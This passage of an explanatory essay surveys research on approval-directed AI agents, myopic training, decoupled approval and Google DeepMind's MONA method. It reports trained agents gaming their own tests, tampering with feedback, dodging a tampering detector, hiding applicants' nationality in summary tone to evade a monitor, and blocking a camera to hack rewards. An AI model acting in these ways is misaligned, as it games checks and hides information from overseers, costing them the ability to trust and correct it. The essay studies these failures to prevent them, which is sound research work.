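The rule allows some influence. If the agent offers to teach the engineer a better inspection method, she may well approve of the lesson today, even though it will change her later ratings.

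The difference between the columns depends on both what the engineer judges and when she judges it. If the agent describes the plan to its model of her as "a month of briefings on how bridges age", she might give it 85, and then both agents send the reports. Using the overseer's present judgment removes the agent's motive to change her, but it doesn't help if the agent's model of today's overseer already misjudges the plan.

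### The overseer inside is a model

Demski questions how anyone could trust the agent's learned model of human evaluation, and how such an agent could compete with systems that plan ahead.

The agent needs a model of the overseer's judgment because a real person can't judge plans as fast as the agent considers them. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes estimates that even a person on an ordinary day considers several plans a second. At one a second, a working year of 2,000 hours contains 7.2 million plans. An engineer who needed ten minutes to check each plan would get through 12,000 in that time, so supervising a single agent that thought at human speed would take 600 engineers. They would also have to read plans written in the agent's own internal terms, which may mean nothing to them. A learned model therefore has to judge the plans, and it may disagree with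 the person it replaces.

Demski shows how this could happen with an AI that learns from labelled examples what counts as building a bridge. If the AI judges success by camera images, it can fool itself by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. Trainers can label that trick as a failure, but they can't anticipate every trick, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while its definition of success stays fixed.

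It would be better for the AI to judge by its model of the physical situation. It could then reject an unfamiliar trick on the grounds that nobody is building a bridge. But another definition, "whatever people labelled as bridge-building in this training set", fits the labels at least as well as the intended one, and better wherever someone mislabelled an example. Trainers can't rule it out with more labels of the same kind, because it agrees with every label they add.

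A model of the engineer is ambiguous in a similar way. From her past ratings, it could learn to predict either what she would think of a plan if she understood it or what number she would write on the form. These usually match, but they differ for a plan that hides postponed repairs in the appendix she never opens. A model that has learned to predict the number will approve that plan, even if it judges the plan before the agent acts.

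Demski suggests that people could judge the AI's hypotheses as well as its examples. They might classify cases of bridge-building in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything, which would separate the two definitions. He isn't sure exactly how this should work. The AI would also have to explain what it has learned in terms that people understand, which is a large unsolved problem close to what Christiano calls informed oversight.

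### Where the need for robustness returns

The agent now maximizes the substitute's score, so the substitute's errors matter in the same way as an outside evaluator's. If the substitute gives its highest score to one disastrous plan in a million, an agent that compares all million will choose that plan, without intending or needing to manipulate the engineer.

A model of the overseer is easier to exploit than a human overseer in one respect, because the agent can query it as often as it likes without raising suspicion. An engineer who receives ten thousand strange proposals in a morning will suspect that something is wrong. The adversary that beat the Go program KataGo had a similar advantage, since it could practise against KataGo freely.

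The design gives some protection, because a good substitute, like the engineer, would give a low score to the plan "look for proposals that the substitute overrates". Internal approval-direction relies on this kind of veto, but the veto has the same gap here, because a planner that picks the highest-scoring of many options can end up with one the substitute overrates without looking for it. And if training has taught the agent to want high scores from the substitute, the agent is a grader-optimizer with its evaluator inside it, like Turner's evaluation-child with the mental model of his mother.

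Competing with other systems is a separate difficulty. Demski worries that an agent guided by approval of individual actions gives up the advantages of planning ahead. Byrnes describes a related disadvantage, which concerns knowledge. An agent whose overseer is outside it can think in concepts she has never heard of and show her the result. But if a substitute for her inside the agent judges its thoughts, the substitute has to judge those concepts too, knowing only what she knows.

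A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated person understands. The AI must have built its strange new concept from other concepts, some of which may be easier to explain. This could extend what the simulated person can judge, but the reward also gives the AI a reason to produce explanations that only seem clear.

A substitute that rejects every idea it can't follow makes the agent less useful but no more dangerous. The substitute needs to be robust because its judgments can differ from the person's. Its limited understanding adds to this problem if developers, to keep up with their competitors, let it approve ideas it doesn't understand. Its scores for those ideas are then little better than guesses, and a wide search will favour the ones it has overrated most.

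### Pride as a working example

Byrnes defends approval-direction without relying on iterated amplification, which he rejects. He doesn't expect systems built that way to become powerful enough to matter much to either the danger from superintelligent AI or its solution. He works instead on hypothetical "brain-like" AI, which would learn by the same principles as the human brain. He thinks people are already an example of the overseer's judgment working inside the agent.

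Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who takes pride in his honesty. Alex greatly admires someone who values honesty, whom Byrnes names Hugh after Christiano's overseer. A few words of praise from Hugh would mean a great deal to Alex, and Alex may be sure he could win them by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The plan therefore seems bad to Alex now, whatever praise it might bring later.

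Byrnes attributes this to *Approval Reward*, his name for a hypothesized part of the brain's innate reward system. It makes people feel good when someone they like or admire thinks well of them, and to a lesser degree when they only imagine it. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he contrasts it with a person secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He expects the robot to learn a desire to be noticed following the rules, and to be ruthless and deceptive underneath. Because Approval Reward depends on the agent's own thoughts rather than on what an observer sees, a deceptive plan can feel bad before anyone could discover it.

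If Byrnes is right about Alex, an intelligent agent can care about a person's good opinion and still dislike the idea of getting it by deceit. That is useful evidence that the design is possible, but weaker evidence that it is reliable. Byrnes grants that Alex might go ahead with the trick if other motives outweighed his pride. He also notes that Alex is guided by his beliefs about Hugh's values, which may be wrong. The imagined Hugh is another learned substitute, and Alex tests it with far fewer plans than a powerful AI would.

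Byrnes doesn't claim to have solved either of Demski's difficulties. He says he doesn't know what follows for AI, and he told a commenter that he had "no such plan" for aligning a powerful AI.

### Approval without feedback

The same commenter asked what would keep imagined approval accurate. If it diverged from what is good, no feedback loop would correct it. The commenter also doubted that the human example would carry over, since the people who improve the world may do so partly because their intelligence is limited.

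Byrnes replied that he studies such cases to learn how motivation works and doesn't mean to copy them directly. The Wright brothers learned from soaring birds, he wrote, but their plane didn't look like a bird. He argued that if even a few people sometimes do something, a brain can do it, and he can try to find out how. He believes that some people act on their self-image when they are confident that nobody will find out, or even when they are confident that the people they care about most will despise them for it. In his view, this motive grows out of a lifetime of real approval but is very different from planning to win approval in the future.

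The reply defends the example but doesn't answer the question about feedback. Correction would have to come from the real overseer. If the substitute keeps learning from the engineer's ratings, an outsider who misleads her also changes the substitute, but if it stops learning, nobody can correct the mistakes it already makes. An agent that respects her present judgment has no motive to corrupt the feedback, as long as the substitute recognises corruption when the agent considers it.

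Later in 2026, Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presented a related worry as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suspects that honesty depends on a slight chance of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. The pessimist worries that a superintelligent AI could devise lies that it couldn't imagine anyone discovering, and then nothing would hold it back. The optimist answers that people also try to live up to cartoon characters, even though they can't hope to impress them and have no reason to brainwash them. The pessimist allows that this may work for a while, but points out that people start to behave badly or erratically when they lose social contact or gain unchecked power. The optimist hopes that whatever makes people need this contact is a setting that designers could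 change in an AI. Byrnes says he went back and forth for a long time on whether the problem is real.

In those notes Byrnes also tentatively favours a direction he calls "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.) People can come to take pride in a trait because someone they admire has it, or because they enjoy something so much that it becomes part of how they see themselves. Byrnes thinks the second route is an important reason people like him want to find the truth and tell others. He would try to give an AI the same motive and then have it work out what to do next. Such an AI would be closer to Turner's value-child than to Christiano's Arthur, because its honesty would depend less on what any overseer, real or imagined, thought of it.

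## Rating single actions instead of whole plans

An overseer who rates one small action at a time seems harder to exploit than one who rates whole plans. The agent compares fewer options at each step, so it is less likely to find one she badly misjudges, and it is hard to hide a trick in a small action. Christiano relied on this when he suggested keeping each of Arthur's actions too small to contain a whole takeover. He admitted that the problem returns if the agent uses the same method to evaluate plans, but thought it would then be easier to handle, since people can watch a plan unfold and take other precautions.

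Turner thinks his criticism largely doesn't apply when the action space, the set of options the agent chooses among at one step, is small. Approval-directed agents search over actions, and there are exponentially fewer actions than plans. In a small action space, he expects adversarial inputs to be a "pretty tame" problem, though he thinks the approach has other problems. But if an action can be as rich as three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart approval-directed agent to find and exploit seriously adversarial inputs.

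### Ten options or 10⁶⁰

Suppose the bridge-maintenance agent makes sixty decisions in a year, with ten options each time. It chooses among ten options at a time if the engineer rates single actions, but among 10⁶⁰ if she rates whole plans. The average error in the top-rated option's rating is at most σ√(2 ln N), where N is the number of options and σ is the typical error in her ratings. This limit is 2.15σ for ten options and 16.6σ for 10⁶⁰ options. If her ratings are typically off by 5 points, the limit is about 11 points for a single action and 83 for a whole plan.

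An average error of 83 points on a 100-point scale is an unrealistic forecast, because real errors won't follow the normal curve that far out and no agent can compare 10⁶⁰ plans one by one. At a billion plans a second, that would take more than 10⁴³ years. But an agent can reach very high scores without listing every plan if it improves one plan piece by piece, keeping each change that raises the score. The 83-point average shows how large the error in such a search could get.

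However, the comparison makes the step-by-step agent look better than it is, because that agent makes sixty choices in the year. Suppose the value of the year's work is the sum of the values of its steps, the options at each step are equally good, and the engineer's errors in rating them are independent with spread σ. She then overrates each chosen action by 1.54σ on average, and the whole year's work by 60 × 1.54σ, or about 92σ. An agent that compared whole plans by adding up the same ratings would choose the same plan, because the plan with the highest total has the highest-rated action at every step.

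So small actions protect against errors that depend on how the actions fit together, but not against errors that add up. For example, it may be reasonable to move a bridge inspection from May to September, or to sign a cheaper contract under which the builder's liability ends in August. If the town does both, nobody finds the builder's faults until the town has to pay for them. A search over whole plans can find this pair if the engineer overlooks the connection and likes the savings. An agent that picks each step for its own rating reaches the pair only by chance.

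The sixty choices can still do harm even if nothing selected them together to cause it. If the engineer slightly overrates every saving, the choices all err in the same direction, and the bridges end the year in poor repair.

### When one action is a whole answer

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary may contain around 100,000. Most sequences of tokens are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens are plausible at each point, an answer of sixty tokens (two or three sentences) has 10⁶⁰ plausible versions, as many as the agent's plans for the year.

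| What the agent chooses | Number of options | Ceiling on the winner's average error |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten actions | 10 | 2.15σ |
| One token from the whole vocabulary | 10⁵ | 4.8σ |
| A plan of sixty actions, or a sixty-token answer | 10⁶⁰ | 16.6σ |
| Three paragraphs totalling 300 tokens | 10³⁰⁰ | 37σ |

A single rating for the whole answer also rewards the combined effect of its sentences. A misleading claim in the first paragraph can make the reader more likely to accept a bad recommendation in the third. Rating one action at a time therefore helps little if each action is a complete answer.

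Developers could treat each token as an action instead, but nobody can say whether "the" is a good next token without knowing how the sentence will continue. A reader made a similar objection to Christiano's proposal. If Arthur says that he wants to move his foot, Hugh can think about it for hours and learn nothing, even if the movement is the first step towards releasing a deadly virus. Christiano replied that designers could apply approval at every level, from single bits sent to a motor up to larger actions, and agreed that Hugh has to consider how well an action serves his goals. This limits the benefit of rating smaller actions, because their ratings have to depend more on what the overseer expects to happen next.

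### Ngo's argument against myopic training

In 2020, DeepMind researcher Richard Ngo based a general argument against myopic training on this dependence. In myopic training, each action gets credit only for its immediate score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, earlier actions that led to a reward also get credit for it, usually reduced by a discount factor γ for each step in between. Myopic training sets γ to zero. Ngo thought that this made training much harder and that nobody had shown a clear safety benefit.

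Rating single actions is difficult because the supervisor has to predict their consequences instead of waiting to see them. If an agent sends an email, ordinary training lets her wait for the reply to show how well it worked before giving a high or low reward, but in myopic training she has to judge the email straight away. Ngo also gives the example of AlphaGo. A few lines of code can reward a program for winning at Go, but to rate each move, people would have had to understand its advantages before the program learned to play it. Ngo thought this requirement would have set AlphaGo back by years or decades.

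Ngo also argued that rating actions by their expected consequences brings back the long-term incentives. Suppose a supervisor approves of actions to the extent that she expects them to lead to more berries. Gaining power and resources helps with collecting berries, so if she predicts correctly, the agent learns to seek power and resources, as it would if it were rewarded for the berries themselves. In both cases, the agent can do well by working out what its actions will eventually lead to.

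He gave a formula for turning any set of ratings into rewards for a far-sighted agent. If M(s, a) is the supervisor's rating of action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows, the reward is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Say that γ is 0.9 and the engineer gives 80 to inspecting a bridge and 50 to skipping the inspection. The best action after an inspection would get 60, and the best action after skipping it would get 40. The rewards are then 80 − 54 = 26 for inspecting and 50 − 36 = 14 for skipping. A far-sighted agent adds the discounted value of what follows and gets 26 + 54 = 80 and 14 + 36 = 50, which are the engineer's original ratings. It therefore makes the same choice as the myopic agent.

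Turner objected that this equivalence proves too much. The formula works for any scores, including random ones, and an agent that follows random scores doesn't seek power. He concluded that anyone arguing that approval is dangerous has to explain how the overseer arrives at her ratings. That seems right, but it doesn't refute the berry example, which includes such an explanation.

Shah's main reply was that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. Simple rewards often make gaining power useful, but ratings of actions rarely do, unless the person giving them thinks gaining power is right. He mentioned an agent in a boat-racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person rating each action wouldn't have approved of the circling. Ngo answered that a supervisor who notices bad behaviour can penalise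 it in ordinary training too. Shah largely agreed, but thought people were better at judging actions than at assigning rewards.

### Can an overseer be manipulated by what she predicts?

Some people favour myopic training, in which an agent gets no credit for later ratings, because it gives the agent no reason to manipulate its supervisor over many steps. Ngo doubted that this holds for an agent capable enough to be useful. He imagined one that writes bestselling novels but submits them one paragraph at a time, so that no single paragraph can manipulate anyone. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, which the agent intends to fill with pro-AI propaganda. She predicts the propaganda in enough detail for it to influence her, and so gives the first paragraph a slightly higher rating. Training then reinforces the planning that produced the paragraph.

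If she can't predict the later paragraphs in that much detail, the manipulation fails. But Ngo argued that she then couldn't supervise difficult work either. To reward an agent for making the right nuts and bolts for a rocket, she has to foresee months in advance how they will fit. He thought engineering generally depends more on exact details than persuasion does, so if she could predict well enough to supervise the rocket work, she could probably also predict well enough for the propaganda to succeed.

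This is possible, but the example of the novel favours Ngo's argument, because predicting how a novel will affect readers requires almost reading it. The bridge engineer could foresee "a month of one-sided reports about old bridges" and reject the plan without imagining any report in enough detail to believe it. She is more likely to be misled if she can't tell in advance which reports are one-sided.

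Shah suggested letting the agent finish a series of actions and then rating each one in hindsight. Ngo, who called this "semi-myopia", agreed that it would make the supervisor's job easier. But if the early actions manipulate her into loving the final result, she will rate all the actions highly. She would be assigning the credit herself, and the outcome would be the same as in ordinary training.

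Another disagreement is relevant to the count of sixty choices. Turner compared an agent rewarded for giving him a fun day with one whose actions he approves if he thinks they will lead to a fun adventure. He argued that the second agent would become dangerous only if many nearly independent judgments combined into a dangerous pattern of behaviour. Ngo replied that the judgments aren't independent, because Turner decides every rating by asking the same question about where the action leads.

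In the example of the late inspection and the cheap contract, the engineer rated each decision separately, so the agent found the pair only by chance. If she looks ahead, she may rate the late inspection higher because she foresees the cheap contract and likes the total saving. Her judgment then connects the two steps, although the agent never looks beyond the next rating. If she notices that the two steps are harmful together, she would mark both down. Looking ahead therefore lets her catch harmful combinations, but it also lets her mistakes about combinations affect the agent's choices.

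Demski, who joined the discussion, wanted a definition of myopic training that would capture this. He suggested defining it as training in which small errors in the score don't lead to huge errors in the outcome. Independent mistakes in an overseer's answers to separate questions would be harmless enough, but a false belief about human values that affected many answers would not be. He didn't know how to make this definition precise.

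Hubinger pointed out an exception for agents that imitate their overseer, since they gain nothing from the effect a manipulative answer has on her. Ngo accepted this but didn't expect imitation to compete with other methods.

By the end of their exchange, Shah and Ngo largely agreed about where they differed. Ngo thought useful approval has to come from estimating consequences. Shah thought an overseer who was more capable than the agent could have other ways to judge an action, and he hoped amplification or debate would make her that capable. He agreed that if the agent is more intelligent than its overseer, she will probably have to judge by consequences, and myopic training may be little better than ordinary training. The case for rating single actions therefore depends on keeping the overseer more capable than the agent, at least for difficult work. Shah later worked on a method of this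 kind called MONA, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested with language models.

They also agreed that myopic training doesn't ensure short-sighted thinking. An agent that predicts an overseer's view of the distant future may itself have to think about that future, and training can't guarantee that it does so only to predict her ratings.

### Decoupled approval

Ngo conceded that myopic and ordinary training can differ sharply if the agent can tamper with its feedback during training. An ordinary agent learns to seek out situations where it can raise its score, while a myopic one learns only to take such opportunities when they arise. He didn't think this mattered much in practice, because an agent would be unlikely to discover a serious form of tampering by chance. Later that year he helped develop a method for removing the remaining incentive, which *Avoiding Tampering Incentives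 in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) described and tested.

Suppose one of the agent's options is to press a hidden button that adds 10 points to whatever rating arrives next. If the rating is for the action the agent has just taken, pressing the button gets the extra points and training reinforces it. Christiano had already proposed asking Hugh to rate actions that Arthur doesn't take. Decoupled approval turns this idea into a training procedure:

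1. In situation s, the agent draws an action a at random from its policy π, which gives the probability of each option, and carries it out.
2. It draws a second option k, called the query, independently from the same policy, and asks the overseer to rate k.
3. It receives a rating d̃, which may differ from the overseer's true rating because of what action a did.
4. Training makes k more likely in proportion to d̃ and doesn't reinforce a.

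For an agent with adjustable parameters θ, the update is

θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇ log π(k | s),

where α sets the size of the change and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make k more likely. If k were always the same as a, this would be ordinary training on approval.

Uesato and colleagues prove that, under decoupling, tampering doesn't affect the average update if it adds the same amount to the rating whichever action the overseer is rating. They illustrate this with two actions. The good one has a true rating of 1, and the tampering one has a true rating of 0 but adds 10 to the rating the agent receives. In ordinary training on approval, the agent receives 1 for the good action and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Under decoupling, if the agent tampers with probability p, the average rating it receives is 1 + 10p when the overseer rates the good action and 10p when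 the overseer rates tampering, so the good action is ahead by 1 whatever p is.

In 100 runs of this two-action problem, the decoupled agent preferred the good action more than 80% of the time in 95 runs, and the ordinary approval-trained agent did so in none. A second test used 1,000 random problems, each with ten situations and four actions. An agent succeeded if it earned more than 80% of the true reward that the agent supplying the ratings could earn. Decoupled training succeeded on all 1,000 problems, and ordinary approval training succeeded on 35%.

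Drawing the action and the query independently isn't always enough to prevent tampering. For Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, the researchers found that a simple decoupled version often learned to tamper. The action and the query come from the same changing policy, so when the agent is inclined to tamper, it tends both to tamper and to ask about tampering. High ratings then coincide with queries about tampering even though one doesn't cause the other. The researchers corrected this by giving larger updates to actions the agent rarely asks about. With the correction, 98 of 100 runs favoured the good action more than 80% of the time, compared with 15 without it.

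### Apples and movable blocks

In the main experiment, an agent collected apples in a simulated 3D world. The distance between two blocks recorded its feedback, and the agent could push or throw the blocks to change the record. Small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

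| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
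| Reference agent whose feedback it couldn't change | 6% | 14.8 |

The policy-gradient version, which uses the update given above, tampered no more often than the reference agent, which had nothing to gain by tampering. But much of the improvement didn't require decoupling. Agents trained myopically on approval of the actions they took mostly collected apples, and threw a block only when they happened to pass one. The researchers warn that myopic training may be enough only in tasks where opportunities to tamper lie away from the best route.

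The detector's failure is a small example of an evaluator that isn't robust. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise tampering, and it caught every episode with tampering when they tested it on an agent it hadn't seen. They then trained a new agent with a penalty whenever the detector flagged tampering. That agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's cutoff. Decoupled approval did better without a detector because it removed the reward for tampering.

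These experiments tested incentives rather than human judgment. A neural network that had learned the task from the true rewards rated the actions, so the ratings were accurate about apples but ignored tampering. The final results averaged two training runs per agent and usually took around 100 million steps of experience, far more than people could supervise by hand.

### What decoupling leaves to the overseer

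In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah related decoupled approval to designs that work like Demski's observation-utility agents. Like those designs, decoupled approval doesn't correct the evaluator's own mistakes.

The proof also fails for what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise only their own ratings. For example, an agent might send the engineer an article that praises sending her such articles. In the two-action example, suppose tampering adds 10 points only when the query is about tampering. The average rating for tampering is then 10p, while the good action always gets 1. The agent learns to tamper if p starts above 10%, and learns not to if it starts below. This resembles the self-fulfilling prophecy in Christiano's example of HACK and NULL. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling would usually still work if such actions were rare enough at the start,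 but they left the proof to future work.

The researchers expected that people would want to rate large actions, such as an instruction to go to a certain place, because a person can't sensibly judge each command to a robot's motors. But one large action can start a long sequence of smaller ones that includes tampering. Even a myopic agent could gain from such an action if the action were rated afterwards, which is a reason for decoupling. Decoupling makes the overseer's work harder, though, because she often has to rate an action without seeing what it would have done.

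The method also assumes that her untampered ratings are accurate. To explain decoupling, the researchers describe a slower system in which the agent sends the overseer a written description of each action and waits for her rating before acting. The action can't change its own rating, because it hasn't happened yet, but the description can still mislead her. Suppose the bridge agent proposes to "shorten the report by moving routine items to the appendix". The engineer rates this 90 out of 100, though she would rate it 5 if she knew the routine items were urgent repairs. Decoupled training then reinforces the proposal with an untampered rating of 90 whenever it is the query.

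## MONA, a method that trains on approval of each step

Decoupled approval still relies on the overseer to judge each action correctly. In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shah, published Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method for an overseer who can't recognise every trick (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The agent learns from one step at a time, and its only training signal for planning ahead is the overseer's forecast of how useful each step will be.

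Reward hacking means getting a high training score in a way the designers didn't intend. A *single-step* hack is one bad action that earns a high reward. A *multi-step* hack needs at least two steps that earn the reward together but not separately, such as covering a sensor and then doing what the sensor was there to prevent. MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but not for single-step ones. Farquhar and colleagues consider this progress because they think single actions are easier to judge than long plans.

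### What drops out of the objective

Write sᵢ for the situation at step i, aᵢ for the action, r for the reward and T for the last step. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the aᵢ that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱ r(s_T, a_T)],

where E is the average over what might happen next and γ is the discount factor. MONA trains it to maximize

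rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

The first term, rᴵ, is the immediate reward, as in the ordinary objective. The approval rᴬ replaces the whole bracket, so the agent no longer has a reason to use this step to make later rewards easier to get. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the task, made without seeing what the step leads to.

Suppose the bridge agent first writes a checklist of defects and then a repair plan, which is scored on the percentage of the checklist it covers. The engineer gives a thorough checklist 8 points and a thin one 6. The plan would score 70 against the thorough checklist and 100 against the thin one. Under ordinary training with no discounting, the thorough checklist leads to a total of 8 + 70 = 78 and the thin one to 6 + 100 = 106, so the agent learns to write thin checklists. MONA compares only the 8 and the 6, so the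 agent learns to write thorough ones. The engineer only has to prefer the thorough checklist, without working out why an agent might want a thin one. If she gave both 8, training would favour neither, and the agent's choice would depend on its existing habits.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a matching result about incentives. Using a diagram of which quantities influence which, they say that an agent has an incentive to control a quantity if the quantity lies on a path from the agent's action to something that training rewards. In ordinary training, every later situation and reward lies on such a path, but in MONA only the situation and rewards of the current step do. Those rewards include the overseer's approval, so the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of the step.

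Rating every step isn't enough to get this effect. Developers often reward a language model for individual steps of its reasoning and then train it on the sum, so a large reward at the end can still make up for a bad step at the beginning. In their main experiments with language models, Farquhar and colleagues rated the ordinary agent and the MONA agent in the same way. The agents differed only in whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first.

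### Writing tests and then code

In the first experiment, an agent built on Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem in English. It wrote ten tests meant to capture the problem's requirements, then wrote code to pass them. A separate, fixed copy of the same model acted as the overseer and rated the tests. It was instructed to judge whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code's score was based on the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. This score counted ten times as much as the overseer's rating of the tests.

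The researchers trained on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so they left room for improvement by telling it that it was a "bad programmer".

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating consistently. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. Later it tended to write functions that always returned the same value. The MONA agent sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents did better on the tests they had written and worse on independent tests they hadn't seen.

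The podcast host Daniel Filan questioned this result in a 2025 interview with David Lindner, one of the method's developers. Ten copies of an easy test are all correct, so an overseer who checks only correctness should rate them as highly as ten good tests. Lindner thought the rating model probably rated varied tests slightly higher despite its instructions, and said the team hadn't tried one that judged correctness alone. He expected the agent to keep writing sensible tests even with such a rater, because nothing would push it away from its initial behavior. Filan was less sure, since trivial tests are the easiest to write.

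The experiment therefore supports the claim that MONA removes the reward for writing easy tests, but an overseer with a slight preference for good tests may also have contributed to the result. In *MONA*, their blog post about the research, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that the agent learned to write good tests even when its training included episodes with easy ones. That makes it less likely that the MONA agents never came across the strategy of writing easy tests.

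### Loan decisions and a hidden signal

The second experiment used the same language model to assess invented loan applications. In the first step, the agent summarised an application. In the second, it accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only its own summary. The researchers wanted the agent to ignore nationality, and a fixed copy of the model penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality. That penalty was the only approval signal for the first step.

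Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that an agent could earn more reward by using nationality. They marked an application for acceptance if income exceeded expenses, reversed 30% of the answers at random, and then made every applicant with the answer "accept" Welsh and every applicant with the answer "reject" English. Nationality predicted the right answer every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

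The ordinary agents scored far above 0.4 while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. They had learned to pass on nationality through the tone of the summary. In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary for the Welsh version mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and the summary for the English version emphasised how little money was left over. When the researchers switched only the nationality on applications, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores stayed at about 0.4.

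The penalty may not have caused the ordinary agents to conceal what they were doing. In one run the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the agent still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden signals that a monitor misses, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes them.

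### A camera that the agent can block

The third experiment tested longer sequences in a simple grid world. An agent on a four-by-four board was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole in the corner. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. The agent earned 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 points for each move, with a limit of 50 moves. It could score higher by blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

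The researchers calculated the approval here rather than getting it from a person or language model. They first computed an ideal policy using a reward, hidden from the agent under test, that penalised the second box. They then based the approval for each move on how well the ideal policy could expect to do from the resulting position. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval, because the ideal policy would never take advantage of a blocked camera.

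With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box as intended. When it optimized over more steps, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this took few moves and eventually from all of them. When the researchers required two or three boxes to hide the hole, the agent could optimize over more steps before it started to cheat.

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural networks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Nathan Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from the data DeepMind released. The ordinary agent hacked its reward 91.5% of the time and did what the designers wanted 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from an agent that always cheated. The agent stopped cheating in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the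 task. This is the best evidence that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't merely keep the agent from discovering the hack.

The researchers also added random errors to the approval. The agent then had to look several steps ahead to do the task well, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons. Lindner told Filan that the errors did much less harm than he had expected. Filan pointed out that people's mistakes aren't random, and Lindner agreed that random errors are fairly benign. An overseer who systematically favours moves that happen to prepare a hack would be more dangerous, and Lindner called it an open question whether real overseers have this bias.

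A fourth experiment gave no usable comparison. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways to coordinate, including signals hidden in their opening bids, but always went back to competing, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

### What the agent can still do in one step

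The coding agents sometimes used a trick that needed only the second step: they wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The penalty for length, not MONA, removed the incentive to do this. Flattery also works in one step if the overseer rates a reply higher because it agrees with her. The evaluator therefore needs to be as robust within each step as it would without MONA.

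How much this leaves open depends on the size of a step. Lindner told Filan that developers should choose the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. They would have to find that length by studying possible attacks and testing how well their overseers judge work of different lengths. An overseer might, for instance, assess a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. Lindner also said that the usual way of training chat models on human ratings is "kind of MONA already", since developers typically optimize a single response.

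Even a perfect one-step optimizer might end up carrying out a multi-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues give a small counterexample in which an agent chooses between two three-step paths. The rewards are 1, −10 and 100 along path A, and −1, 10 and −100 along path B.

| Steps the agent looks ahead | Total on path A | Total on path B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | A |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | B |
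| 3 | 91 | −91 | A |

The agent that looks one step ahead gets the best possible result by luck, and the agent that looks two steps ahead gets the worst. An agent could also stumble into a long reward hack by luck, if the first move happened to look good for some other reason. The researchers therefore couldn't prove that MONA rules out any class of hacks. They think such accidents are much less likely than hacks that training searches for. That seems reasonable, though their likelihood depends on how often the preparation for a hack looks like good work.

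Their blog post also raises the possibility that training could produce an agent that has its own aims and takes a single step to commit its later selves to them. MONA gives no reward for that step, but the agent might take it anyway.

### How to produce the approval

The rule that the overseer mustn't judge by results is unusual, because results would normally improve her judgment. Farquhar and colleagues compare six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

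1. The overseer imagines finishing the task herself and approves of a step if it would help her.
2. She predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. She delegates the prediction to a research team or to a prediction market, in which people bet on the outcome.
4. She actually finishes the task herself, in a simulation or in reality, and bases her approval on the result.
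5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation, and she bases her approval on that result.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and she calculates the approval from its rewards just as ordinary training would.

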